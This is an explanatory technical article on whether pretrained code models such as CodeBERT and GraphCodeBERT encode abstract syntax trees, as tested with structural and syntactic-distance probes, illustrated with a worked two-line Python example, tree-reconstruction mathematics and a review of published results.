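# Recovering abstract syntax trees from code model embeddings with syntactic-distance probes

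## Syntax trees, code models and probes

A code model is a neural network that learns from source code, usually by predicting masked tokens. It receives a program as a flat sequence of tokens, with nothing to mark which ones belong together. A compiler starts from the same sequence but soon runs a parser, which groups the tokens into expressions, statements and blocks and records the grouping as a tree. The code model has no parsing step, which raises the question of whether it represents the tree anyway.

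Code models might encode syntax trees. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, argue that a model cannot complete code well unless it learns enough syntax to predict a valid next token. But code is repetitive, so a model could predict many tokens from the two or three before them, without using a tree. Researchers have tried to settle the question with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property of the tree from the code model's internal vectors. If a very small probe can rebuild most of the tree, the vectors probably already contained most of it. This inference has gaps, and much of the work in the field tries to close them.

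### The tree of a two-line program

Two lines of Python will serve as the example throughout:

```python
selected = element
break
```

They come from Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, where they form the else branch of an if statement inside a for loop. A parser turns them into this abstract syntax tree (AST):

```
block
    expression_statement
        assignment
            selected
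            =
            element
    break_statement
        break
```

The block is at the top of the tree and has two children, one for each line. The first child, expression_statement, holds a single assignment, which holds three tokens. The second child, break_statement, holds only the token `break`.

Four of the tree's eight nodes (`selected`, `=`, `element` and `break`) are leaves, which are tokens of the code. The other four are internal nodes, constructs that span one or more tokens but have no token of their own. For example, the code does not contain the word "assignment", and Python marks a block only by indentation. A model that represents the tree has to infer the internal nodes from context.

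An AST in the strict sense used in compiler textbooks is sparser, because it omits punctuation and keywords that the structure makes redundant. Python's own `ast` module stores the first line as an assignment node with two names under it and no equals sign, and the second as a break node with nothing under it. The studies of code models take their trees from tree-sitter, an open-source parsing tool that covers many languages and keeps these tokens as leaves. In the example from *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the keywords `for` and `in` are two leaves with the same parent. The "AST" of this literature is therefore close to a full parse tree in textbook terms.

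The choice gives every token of the code a place in the tree, so a researcher can measure the distance in the tree between any two tokens. But it also makes some of the tree very easy to guess. The keyword `break` is a near-certain sign of the break_statement above it, so a probe can get such a node right with little more than a list of keywords. Grouping `selected`, `=` and `element` under one node, and closing that node before `break`, requires more than such a list.

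### From tokens to hidden states

Parsers and language models split code into different tokens. Most code models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from frequent strings of characters and breaks rarer words into several pieces, called subwords. A variable named `max_value` is one leaf in the tree, but a model may receive it as `max`, `_` and `value`, and so have three vectors for one leaf. Wan and colleagues average the vectors of each leaf's subwords to get one vector per leaf, as do Hernández López and colleagues.

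The models themselves are Transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $H^{\ell}$ for the vectors of all the tokens at that layer. Then

$$H^{\ell} = \mathrm{Transformer}_{\ell}(H^{\ell-1}), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L.$$

The model starts with $H^0$, in which each token has a fixed vector from a lookup table plus a vector that encodes its position. The vector for `break` is therefore the same at a given position in every program. Each later layer uses attention to compute a new vector for every token from a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors, so from layer 1 onwards the vector for `break` can depend on the loop around it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or its embedding, at that layer.

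The models here usually have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A model of this size produces 48 hidden states for the four tokens of the example, in addition to the four vectors from the lookup. If the model represents the tree, the evidence should be somewhere in these vectors.

### The code and the models

Nearly all of the training data, and much of the test data, comes from CodeSearchNet, a corpus of functions from public GitHub repositories in six languages (Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby). Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, count about 2.1 million functions with matching English documentation and 6.4 million without. CodeSearchNet excludes functions shorter than three lines and functions with "test" in their names, and it includes only projects that at least one other project uses, so its code is fairly tidy.

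Hernández López and colleagues drew their probing data from the same corpus, taking 20,000 samples to train the probe, 4,000 to test it and 2,000 for validation in each of Python, JavaScript and Go. Some of those functions may well have been in the code models' training data. The corpus is text, so it would not have given the models any syntax trees, but the probing scores are still for the kind of code the models were trained on.

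Five models recur in the studies.

CodeBERT, from Feng and colleagues, has 12 layers and 125 million parameters. It was trained to fill in masked tokens in pairs of documentation and code, and to decide whether each token in a text is the original or a plausible substitute from a simpler model. Neither task involves a parser. Feng and colleagues started from the weights of RoBERTa, a model of English. With the masking task alone, this gave an average code search score of 0.755, compared with 0.700 from random weights. CodeBERT is therefore a model of English with further training on code, which matters when comparing it with RoBERTa. Although it is old, it is still used, and the page for Microsoft's *CodeBERT-base* showed 1.1 million downloads in a month in June 2026.

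*GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren et al., 2020) starts from CodeBERT's weights and continues training on the same corpus. It adds data flow to the training, as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose edges record where each value comes from. In the running example, the graph would have one edge, from `element` to `selected`. In one new training task, the edges of a random fifth of the variables are masked and the model predicts them. In another, the model matches each variable in the graph to its token in the code.

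GraphCodeBERT never had the syntax tree as a training target, although Wan and colleagues' statement that it explicitly incorporates the syntax structure of code could suggest otherwise. Guo and colleagues decided against using the AST because they considered its hierarchy unnecessarily deep. They did extract the data flow from a tree built by tree-sitter, so the model received a little of the parser's information indirectly.

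CodeT5 is an encoder-decoder model with 12 layers that read the input and 12 that write the output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained it on CodeSearchNet, with C and C# added, to tell which tokens are identifiers (names that a programmer chose, such as `selected`), to recover identifiers when they are masked, and to translate between code and English. The first task gives the model a little syntactic supervision, one yes-or-no label per token. Hernández López and colleagues probed only the encoder.

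Hugging Face's *CodeBERTa* is a small model with 6 layers and 84 million parameters. It was trained from scratch on about 2 million CodeSearchNet functions, so unlike CodeBERT it does not build on an earlier model of English. Its vocabulary also comes from code and produces sequences 33 to 50 per cent shorter than RoBERTa's vocabulary does for the same text, which leaves fewer subwords to average.

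RoBERTa, the last of the five, has the same architecture as CodeBERT but was trained on English text, which Hernández López and colleagues list as a corpus of books and English Wikipedia. They included it as a check, because whatever a probe finds in RoBERTa cannot come from training on a code corpus.

### What a probe is

To probe a code model, a researcher runs programs through it, stores the hidden states of one layer, and trains a second model to predict some property from those states. The code model's weights stay fixed so that the result reflects what the model has already learned rather than what it could learn with further training.

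The plainest probe is a linear classifier. Suppose the property is the type of construct that a token belongs to, with 20 possible types. For each type $k$ the probe has a vector of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and for a hidden state $h$ it predicts the type with the highest score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

With hidden states of 768 numbers that comes to 15,380 parameters, against CodeBERT's 125 million.

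Researchers keep probes this small because a large one could learn to parse by itself. A powerful network that received the lookup vectors for all the tokens of a program, and was trained on enough trees, would output good trees whatever the code model had learned, because the lookup vectors identify the tokens and a parser needs nothing else. A linear probe that receives only the vector for `element` has no access to the neighbouring tokens. If it predicts anything about them beyond what follows from how `element` is usually used, that information must have come through the code model's layers.

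A linear probe can find only what a weighted sum can extract, so a low score may mean that the information is absent or that the model encodes it in a more complex form. Karmakar and Robbes make this point about their own weakest result and propose trying a probe with a hidden layer. They also warn against reading much into raw accuracy, because they see probes as a way to compare models, or layers within a model.

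### The first probes of code models

Karmakar and Robbes built the first set of probing tasks for code models. The only earlier probing task they knew of was a coarse one in the CodeBERT paper. They made four balanced datasets of 10,000 samples each from methods in compilable Java projects, then trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of CodeBERT, CodeBERTa, GraphCodeBERT and BERT. BERT, which was trained on English, served as the baseline.

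Their syntactic task was AST node tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 20 node types. In the second task, the probe predicted cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, on a scale from 0 to 9. In the third, it classified snippets by length into five ranges. For the fourth, they swapped neighbouring letters in the names of primitive types, so that `int` might become `itn`, and the probe had to distinguish the altered snippets from unaltered ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

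| Model | Node type | Complexity | Length | Invalid type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 50.00 |
| BERT (English) | 89.90 | 42.65 | 76.05 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 89.45 | 41.40 | 68.15 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 92.55 | 40.80 | 70.35 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 85.50 | 46.70 | 71.10 | 97.20 |

All four models score far above chance. Surprisingly, BERT beats CodeBERT on three of the four tasks, including node tagging, and beats every code model on the length task. GraphCodeBERT, the only model whose training used a parser, has the lowest node-tagging score. Karmakar and Robbes suggest that this may be because it lacks its data-flow context when the prediction is based on a single token, but they did not test this.

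Training on code gave a clear advantage only in detecting invalid types, where GraphCodeBERT did better with 100 training samples than BERT did with 10,000. Karmakar and Robbes classify this task as semantic, but that label seems too strong, since a model may need little more than frequent exposure to `int` to detect the misspelling `itn`.

Karmakar and Robbes doubt that BERT really understands code. They think the more likely explanation is that the code models encode these properties less well than people had assumed. They find the layer results somewhat reassuring, because BERT's accuracy on code was about the same at every layer, while the code models' accuracy varied between layers.

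Vocabulary could also explain the node-tag results. If a token's type follows mostly from the token itself, as break_statement follows from `break`, then any model that keeps its tokens distinct will give a linear probe most of the information required, whether the model was trained on Java or English. The table has only guessing and BERT for comparison. It lacks the natural control, an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 90 per cent is due to syntax and how much to vocabulary. Karmakar and Robbes reasonably call their results early.

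Even perfect node tagging would not recover the tree. A probe could label `element` as part of an assignment without any information on where the assignment starts, where it ends, or which node is its parent. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, extended the approach to more models and tasks, including predicting a token's depth in the tree. Wan and colleagues tried to recover the shape of the whole tree with a structural probe, a linear map that turns distances between hidden states into distances between leaves. Hernández López and colleagues then developed AST-Probe, which predicts the tree's shape together with the names of its internal nodes.

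## How distances and depths determine a syntax tree

A probe outputs numbers, so to predict a tree, researchers must first encode it as numbers from which it can be rebuilt. Studies of code models use two encodings. The structural probe of Wan and colleagues predicts path distance, the number of edges between two leaves. AST-Probe predicts syntactic distance, which has one value for each pair of adjacent tokens and records only the order in which the code splits into parts. Both can be computed from the parser's tree by counting, but they keep different information about the tree, and vectors that fit one perfectly can be wrong for the other.

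### Trees in which every node is a word

Structural probes come from research on English. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) designed theirs for dependency trees, in which every node is a word and each edge joins a word to the one that governs it. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one edge from "was", and "store" is four edges from "was".

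The blog post about that work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, explains that a tree can be recovered from its distances by joining every two words at distance 1. Depth then gives the direction of each edge, because the deeper word is the governed one.

Predicted distances are rarely exactly 1, so researchers find the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total length. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) still rebuild dependency trees this way in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. Hayamizu and Fukumizu (2015) proved in *On minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* that if the distances come from a tree with no nodes besides the given points, that tree is the unique minimum spanning tree.

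Wan and colleagues give the same rule for code, that two nodes are neighbours if their distance is 1. But the probe only measures distances between tokens, which are all leaves of the AST, and the rule would join none of them. A path from one leaf to another goes up at least one edge and down at least one, so two leaves are always at least 2 apart. In their example, the siblings `for` and `in` are at distance 2.

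The minimum spanning tree does not help either. These are the path distances in the running example:

| | `selected` | `=` | `element` | `break` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `selected` | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| `=` | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| `element` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| `break` | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A minimum spanning tree of the four tokens has two edges of length 2 and one of length 5. Nine trees have this total length, and none contains a node for the assignment or the block.

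### Recovering nodes that have no token

Evolutionary biologists also have to reconstruct a tree from its leaves. They can measure genetic distances between living species, which are the leaves of an evolutionary tree, but the ancestors at its internal nodes are gone. Their mathematics therefore suits ASTs better than the mathematics of dependency trees does.

Its central result is the four-point condition. Write $D(i,j)$ for the path distance between leaves $i$ and $j$. Any four leaves can pair off in three ways, which gives three sums:

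$$D(i,j)+D(k,l), \qquad D(i,k)+D(j,l), \qquad D(i,l)+D(j,k).$$

The condition is that the two largest sums are equal. A table of distances comes from some tree with positive edge lengths if and only if every four points meet this condition. *Behind Every Great Tree is a Great (Phylogenetic) Network* (2017) credits this criterion to Buneman in 1971, but *Buneman's theorem for trees with exactly n vertices* (Baldisserri, 2014) also cites papers from 1964 and 1969 for it.

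Suppose the second line of the example were `return total` instead of `break`. The new statement has two leaves, each at distance 5 from the tokens of the assignment. Pairing `selected`, `element`, `return` and `total` by line gives a sum of 2 + 2 = 4, while the other two pairings each give 5 + 5 = 10. The pairing with the smallest sum groups the tokens that belong together. The gap of 6 is twice the three edges between the assignment node and the return_statement node, because each of the larger sums counts those edges twice.

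In the actual example, all three sums are 2 + 5 = 7. As Baldisserri shows, three equal sums mean that the smallest tree connecting the four points is a star, with a single centre and an arm to each point. The length of an arm follows from any three of the leaves:

$$\text{distance from } i \text{ to the centre} = \frac{D(i,j)+D(i,k)-D(j,k)}{2}.$$

For `selected`, with `=` and `element` as the other two leaves, this gives (2 + 2 − 2)/2 = 1. For `break`, with `selected` and `=`, it gives (5 + 5 − 2)/2 = 4. So the distances imply an assignment node one edge from each of the three assignment tokens and four edges from `break`.

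The rule for dependency trees fails because no token is at the centre of this star. Hayamizu and Fukumizu warn that points at equal distances from each other, as here, satisfy the four-point condition but form a tree only when an extra, unlabelled node joins them. Baldisserri gives the further conditions that distances must meet if the given points are to be the only nodes. One is that whenever the three sums in the four-point condition are equal, one of the given points must lie at the centre.

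The tree is also unique if no node has exactly two edges. *'Lassoing' a phylogenetic tree I* (Dress, Huber and Steel, 2011) states the classical result that, under this condition, the distances between leaves determine the tree and all its edge lengths. A node with exactly two edges sits in the middle of a path, so adding or removing it changes no distance between leaves if the path's total length stays the same.

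ASTs have many of these nodes. In the example, expression_statement and break_statement each have one parent and one child, and the block has two children and no parent. But every edge of an AST has length 1, so a path of length 4 must have three nodes between its ends. We can therefore recover expression_statement, block and break_statement from the distances as three unnamed nodes in a row, but we can't tell which one is the root.

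### Depth and the root

The depths determine which node is the root. The three assignment tokens have depth 3 and `break` has depth 2, so the root is two edges from `break` on the path towards the assignment. This node is the block, the middle of the three unnamed nodes. Counting three edges from `selected` leads to the same node.

There is a convenient formula for the general case. Let $a$ be the lowest common ancestor of leaves $i$ and $j$, the deepest node that has both of them below it. The path from $i$ to $j$ climbs to $a$ and comes down again, so

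$$D(i,j) = \big(\mathrm{depth}(i)-\mathrm{depth}(a)\big)+\big(\mathrm{depth}(j)-\mathrm{depth}(a)\big),$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{depth}(a) = \frac{\mathrm{depth}(i)+\mathrm{depth}(j)-D(i,j)}{2}.$$

For `selected` and `element`, this is (3 + 3 − 2)/2 = 2, the depth of the assignment. For `element` and `break`, it is (3 + 2 − 5)/2 = 0, the depth of the block. The formula is the earlier one for the arm of a star, with the root as one of the three points.

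Depths also reveal nodes above the point where the leaves meet. If the block were the only child of another node, no path between two leaves would pass through that node, so the distances would stay the same. But every depth would rise by 1, and the formula would give the block a depth of 1.

Since the code gives the order of the tokens, the depths of the leaves and the distances between adjacent tokens are enough to determine the tree. In the example, the lowest common ancestors of the adjacent pairs are at depths 2, 2 and 0. The lowest common ancestor of any longer stretch of code is the shallowest of the ancestors for the adjacent pairs within it. A program of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairwise distances, but 99 adjacent distances and 100 depths determine the shape of its tree.

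A probe predicts each distance with some error, so its table of predictions will usually violate the four-point condition, which means that no tree has exactly those distances. True path distances are whole numbers, so rounding corrects any error below one half. *Reconstructing Trees from Subtree Weights* (Pachter and Speyer, 2004) gives a similar margin for a more general problem in which edges can have any length: errors below half the shortest edge leave the reconstructed tree unchanged. Larger errors require a method for finding the best-fitting tree, and different methods can give different trees from the same predictions.

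### Why the probe squares the distance

The structural probe has to recover path distances from vectors, but straight-line distance between vectors cannot match path distance for every tree. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, prove this with a root and three children. Each child should be at distance 1 from the root and 2 from the other children. Two children can be 2 apart and both 1 from the root only if the root is halfway between them. The root must therefore be halfway between the first and second children and also halfway between the first and third. This puts the second and third children at the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

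That proof needs the root as one of the points, but a probe of an AST has only the leaves. The four leaves of the running example do fit, as a triangle with sides of 2 and a fourth point at distance 5 from each corner, but the leaves of larger programs may not. For example, in a JavaScript block with ten assignments, the opening brace is a leaf directly under the block, and each assignment has a variable three edges below the block. The brace should therefore be at distance 4 from ten points that are all 6 apart. But no point in a space of any dimension is closer than about 4.02 to all ten, so the brace cannot be placed at the right distance from all of them.

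Squared distance avoids the problem, and Coenen and colleagues give a construction that works for every tree. Each edge gets its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others. The root goes at the origin, and every other node goes at the position of its parent plus the vector of the edge between them:

$$f(\text{root}) = 0, \qquad f(v) = f(\text{parent of } v) + e_v.$$

A node's position is therefore the sum of the edge vectors on its path from the root. In the running example, let $e_1$ lead to expression_statement, $e_2$ to the assignment, $e_3$, $e_4$ and $e_5$ to its three tokens, $e_6$ to break_statement and $e_7$ to `break`. Then

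$$f(\texttt{selected}) = e_1+e_2+e_3, \qquad f(\texttt{element}) = e_1+e_2+e_5, \qquad f(\texttt{break}) = e_6+e_7.$$

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a sum of perpendicular unit vectors is the number of vectors in it. The squared lengths of these three positions are 3, 3 and 2, which are the depths of the tokens. The difference between `selected` and `break` is $e_1+e_2+e_3-e_6-e_7$, with squared length 5, and the difference between `selected` and `element` is $e_3-e_5$, with squared length 2. Both squared lengths match the table.

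The construction also gives the ancestor formula a geometric meaning. The dot product of two positions counts the edges that their paths from the root have in common, and this number is the depth of their lowest common ancestor. For `selected` and `element` the shared edges are $e_1$ and $e_2$, so the dot product is 2. The formula itself is the standard identity

$$x\cdot y = \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2}.$$

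Coenen and colleagues also prove that for any exponent below 2, some tree does not fit, so 2 is the smallest exponent that works for all trees. Exponents above 2 also work, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a network would not have to reserve a direction for each edge in advance. It could place each child at its parent's position plus a random vector of about unit length, and the distances would be nearly right. A language model could therefore plausibly hold a tree in this form, but this is not evidence that one does. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's map to BERT, the average squared length of an edge varied from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, whereas in the ideal construction it would always be 1.

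### How many dimensions a program needs

With one perpendicular direction per edge, the eight nodes of the example span seven dimensions. Any $n$ leaves span exactly $n$ dimensions, because each leaf has a last edge that no other leaf shares, so no leaf vector is a combination of the others. If only the distances between leaves matter, the origin can be anywhere and $n-1$ dimensions are enough. No arrangement can use fewer, because two sets of points with the same distances have the same shape. The example's four leaves therefore need three dimensions for their distances, or four if their squared lengths must also equal their depths.

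A structural probe that maps into 64 dimensions can therefore represent the distances exactly for at most 65 tokens. Wan and colleagues trained their probe on code of up to 100 tokens, which requires up to 99 dimensions. A probe that keeps all 768 dimensions of the hidden states could be exact for up to 769 tokens. Any probe of much lower rank (one that maps into far fewer dimensions) can only approximate the distances in a long program.

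The approximation can still be good. Suppose a probe puts every token at the position of its parent. In the example, the three assignment tokens then share one position, three edges away from `break`. One dimension is enough to represent this, and the squared distances are 0 and 3 instead of the true 2 and 5. Every distance is too short by exactly 2, but their order is right, so a score that compares only the order would not be lower. In general, this shortcut needs one dimension fewer than the number of distinct parents, so it saves the most dimensions in code with many tokens under each node.

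*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) argues that Euclidean probes cannot model trees properly and may therefore underestimate how much syntax a model encodes. Its hyperbolic probe instead maps the vectors into a space where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. For English dependency trees, this probe's edge lengths were closer to the true ones than the Euclidean probe's, especially in longer trees.

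The perpendicular construction represents any tree exactly, so "cannot" is too strong. But the construction needs more dimensions for every additional leaf, so a Euclidean probe of fixed rank should have more trouble with longer inputs, which fits the result for longer trees. A low score from such a probe may be partly due to its having too few dimensions.

### Splitting at the largest value

Syntactic distance requires much less. Shen, Lin and colleagues developed it for parsing English in *Straight to the Tree* (2018), and Hernández López and colleagues adapted it for AST-Probe. A program with $n$ tokens has $n-1$ gaps between adjacent tokens, and each gap gets one number. These numbers only have to rank the gaps in the same order as the heights of the lowest common ancestors of the tokens on either side. A node's height is the number of edges from it down to its deepest leaf.

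Formally, let $\tilde d_i$ be the height of the lowest common ancestor of the two tokens on either side of gap $i$. A list $(d_1,\dots,d_{n-1})$ is a valid set of syntactic distances if, for all $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathrm{sign}(d_i-d_j) = \mathrm{sign}(\tilde d_i-\tilde d_j).$$

The method works on binary trees, so it first merges nodes that have a single child and divides larger nodes in two, using an empty label (∅) for any node it has to invent. With the heights in brackets, the example becomes:

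```
block (3)
    expression_statement-assignment (2)
        selected
        ∅ (1)
            =
            element
    break
```

The lowest common ancestor of `selected` and `=` is at height 2, that of `=` and `element` is at height 1, and that of `element` and `break` is at height 3.

To rebuild the tree, the algorithm finds the largest value, splits the code at that gap, and repeats this on each side until only single tokens remain. In the example, the largest value is 3, so the first split separates `selected = element` from `break`. The remaining values in the first part are (2, 1), so the next split separates `selected` from `= element`. The last split separates `=` from `element`. Removing the ∅ node then restores the assignment's three children.

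The method makes the tree binary because real-valued predictions almost never tie. In the original tree, both gaps inside the assignment have the same ancestor and so the same height, and a program could recognise a node with three children by this tie. But if a probe outputs 1.02 and 0.97 for the two gaps, one split appears to be above the other. The ∅ label lets the method undo such a split afterwards.

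Only the ranking of the numbers by size affects the tree. The list (0.4, −7, 0.41) produces the same tree as (2, 1, 3), because the third value is still the largest and the second is still the smallest. A probe's outputs can therefore have any scale and offset. A wrong ranking changes the tree, even if the values differ only slightly. If the first value rises from 2 to 3.5, the algorithm first separates `selected` from everything else, and no node spans the whole assignment any more.

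Different orderings of the distances can produce the same binary tree, although Shen and colleagues describe the relation as one-to-one. Once the algorithm has split the code, it never compares a value on the left with a value on the right, so only the order within each part matters. If the middle of three gaps has the largest value, the tree is the same whichever of the outer two is larger. Three gaps have six possible orders, but four tokens have only five binary trees. For ten tokens, there are 362,880 orders and 4,862 trees. The definition therefore specifies more about the order than is needed to determine the tree, and a probe can put many pairs of gaps in the wrong order and still recover the correct tree.

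### What each encoding keeps

Exact path distances and depths preserve the whole shape of the AST, including chains of single children and nodes with three or more children. Syntactic distances preserve only the grouping of the tokens into a binary tree. In the example, they do not record break_statement and cannot distinguish expression_statement from the assignment below it. AST-Probe recovers these nodes by also predicting labels. Neither encoding contains the names of the internal nodes.

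In return, syntactic distance requires far fewer numbers, and errors in them don't change the tree as long as the relevant order stays the same. Syntactic distances can also support accurate parsing. The English parser of Shen and colleagues, which predicted labels along with the distances, reached an F1 score of 91.8 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed news text.

It is tempting to treat the path distance between adjacent tokens as a syntactic distance, since the values (2, 2, 5) in the running example lead to the right first split. In general they don't. Consider the Python line `return not x.y()`, with heights taken before the tree is made binary:

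| Gap | Path distance | Depth of common ancestor | Height of common ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` / `not` | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| `not` / `x` | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| `x` / `.` | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| `.` / `y` | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| `y` / `(` | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| `(` / `)` | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The first split should come after `return`, where the height is greatest. But the path distance there is only 3, while it is 4 on either side of `x.y`. Paths to `x` and `y` are long even when the common ancestor is close by, because both are deep in the tree. Splitting at the largest path distance would therefore break up `not x.y()` before separating it from `return`.

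Running the splitting algorithm directly on the output of a map that reproduced every path distance perfectly would therefore give the wrong tree for this line. The ancestor formula solves this by removing the effect of the tokens' own depths. Splitting at the shallowest common ancestor then gives the right tree, but it requires the depths as well as the distances. AST-Probe is instead trained so that the squared distances between adjacent tokens follow the order of the heights, so it tests for a different arrangement of the vectors than Wan and colleagues' probe does.

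## Training a linear map to predict tree distances and depths

The perpendicular construction proves that vectors can encode a tree exactly. But a model's hidden states must also encode everything else the model uses, such as which variable a token names, so the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* rejects distances between whole hidden states as a test. Hewitt and Manning look for a linear map that keeps the directions that might encode the tree and shrinks the rest.

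### The structural probe

The probe is a single matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m$ is the size of a hidden state. It maps each hidden state $h_i$ to a vector $Bh_i$ of $k$ numbers. The predicted distance between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the squared distance between their mapped vectors:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = (h_i-h_j)^{\top}B^{\top}B\,(h_i-h_j).$$

For 768-dimensional hidden states, a square matrix $B$ has 589,824 entries, and one that maps to 64 dimensions has 49,152. Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because doing so worked better in practice, and they left explaining why to later work.

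To train the probe, a researcher needs texts with known trees. For a text $s$ of $|s|$ tokens, let $D_s(i,j)$ be the true path distance. Training looks for the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,D_s(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\Big|.$$

The inner sum covers every ordered pair of tokens, so it has $|s|^2$ terms. Dividing by this number gives each program equal weight. Otherwise a program of 100 tokens would have 100 times the weight of a program of 10.

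One shortcut is to put every token at its parent's position. In the running example, this makes the predicted distance off by 2 for each of the 12 ordered pairs of different tokens, so the example adds 24/16 = 1.5 to the loss.

Gradient descent reduces the loss by small changes to $B$. Write $\delta = h_i-h_j$ for one pair. If the predicted distance is too short, a step of size $\eta$ changes $B$ to

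$$B\,(I+2\eta\,\delta\delta^{\top}),$$

which stretches the map along the direction of $\delta$. If the distance is too long, the sign flips and the map shrinks along $\delta$. Every pair in the corpus pulls on the same matrix, so a direction ends up stretched only if differences along it go with distance in the tree across many texts.

Hewitt and Manning train a separate matrix for depth. The prediction is now the squared length of the mapped vector, and the loss is

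$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\Big|\,\mathrm{depth}_s(i)-\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2\,\Big|.$$

There is one term per token, so the division is by $|s|$ rather than its square. In the running example the targets are 3, 3, 3 and 2. (The blog post prints both losses without the absolute value. Taken literally, those versions would reward ever larger predictions.)

Predicting depth, unlike predicting distance, requires the root of every program's syntax tree to lie at the origin of the mapped space.

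### The result on English

Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on the Penn Treebank, using BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent language model. They built a minimum spanning tree from the predicted distances and measured the share of true edges it contained, ignoring punctuation and edge direction. For depth, they checked how often the word with the smallest predicted depth was the root. They also computed rank correlations between the predicted and true values.

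| Input to the probe | Edges found (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order only | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, static vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| ELMo, random layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

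The word-order baseline uses no vectors and joins each word to the next. The random-layer baseline passes ELMo's static vectors through an untrained recurrent layer with random weights, which mixes information between words.

Hewitt and Manning concluded that a linear map that predicts tree distances and depths exists for ELMo and BERT but not for the baselines. This was striking in 2019, since neither model was trained on parse trees. They also found that maps into more than 64 or 128 dimensions recovered no more of the tree, so the relevant part of the hidden states seemed to be small.

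The edge counts support this better than the correlations do. The probe recovers 22 percentage points more of the edges from BERT-large than from the random layer, but the random layer already has a distance correlation of 0.73. Mixing neighbouring words in an untrained layer can therefore produce a fairly high correlation. This matters for code because the correlation is the only one of these measures that Wan and colleagues used.

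### From sentences to programs

Wan and colleagues kept the matrix and the distance loss but replaced the English trees with ASTs. For each function, they used the number of edges between each pair of leaves in the tree as the target distance. They ran the function through CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT and took one vector per leaf from a given layer. They trained a matrix for each layer on Python, Java and PHP code of up to 100 tokens.

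Unlike the probe for English, this one gets no vectors for the nodes that connect its tokens. For example, it has to place `selected`, `=` and `element` at equal distances from an assignment node without having a vector for that node.

The score is a Spearman correlation, which compares two lists by the order of their values. For each token, Hewitt and Manning rank the other tokens by true distance and again by predicted distance, then correlate the two rankings, a procedure Wan and colleagues adopted. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The scores are averaged over texts of the same length, then over the lengths from 5 to 50, so each length has equal weight.

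For Python, CodeBERT's static embeddings scored 0.60. The score rose to 0.69 after one layer and peaked at 0.85 at layer 5 (Wan and colleagues give 84 per cent in their text). GraphCodeBERT reached 0.86 at layer 5.

GraphCodeBERT scored slightly higher than CodeBERT at every layer in all three languages. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the syntax structure in its training, but that training added data flow rather than the AST. GraphCodeBERT also trained for longer than CodeBERT, which could explain the difference too. At layer 5 in Python the difference is only 0.01, and they don't indicate how much the scores vary between runs.

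The rise from 0.60 to 0.85 is more informative. The probe is the same at every layer and gets only two vectors at a time, so the vectors at layer 5 must contain information about the tree that the static ones lack. But Wan and colleagues compared their scores only with static embeddings, so they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of mixing tokens together. For English, Hewitt and Manning used the random layer for this purpose, and it raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.73 with no training.

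### Why static embeddings already score 0.60

A correlation of 0.60 is high for vectors that no attention layer has processed, and part of it probably comes from vocabulary. Some tokens, such as the dot in `x.y`, are usually deep in the tree, and others, such as `def`, are usually near the top. A linear map can give each kind of token a direction roughly perpendicular to the others, with a squared length equal to its usual depth. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two tokens is then roughly the sum of their usual depths. The true tree distance is the sum of the tokens' actual depths when their lowest common ancestor is the root. In other cases, the map still correctly places deep tokens far from most others.

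Token position may also contribute. Tokens that are far apart in the text tend to be far apart in the tree, and in English, word order alone gives a correlation of 0.58 with tree distance. Wan and colleagues describe their baseline only as the word embedding before the Transformer layers, so it is unclear whether it includes the position vector. If it does, a probe could score well by measuring how far apart two tokens are in the text. The study has no word-order baseline for this experiment, so it doesn't show how well text distance alone predicts tree distance in code.

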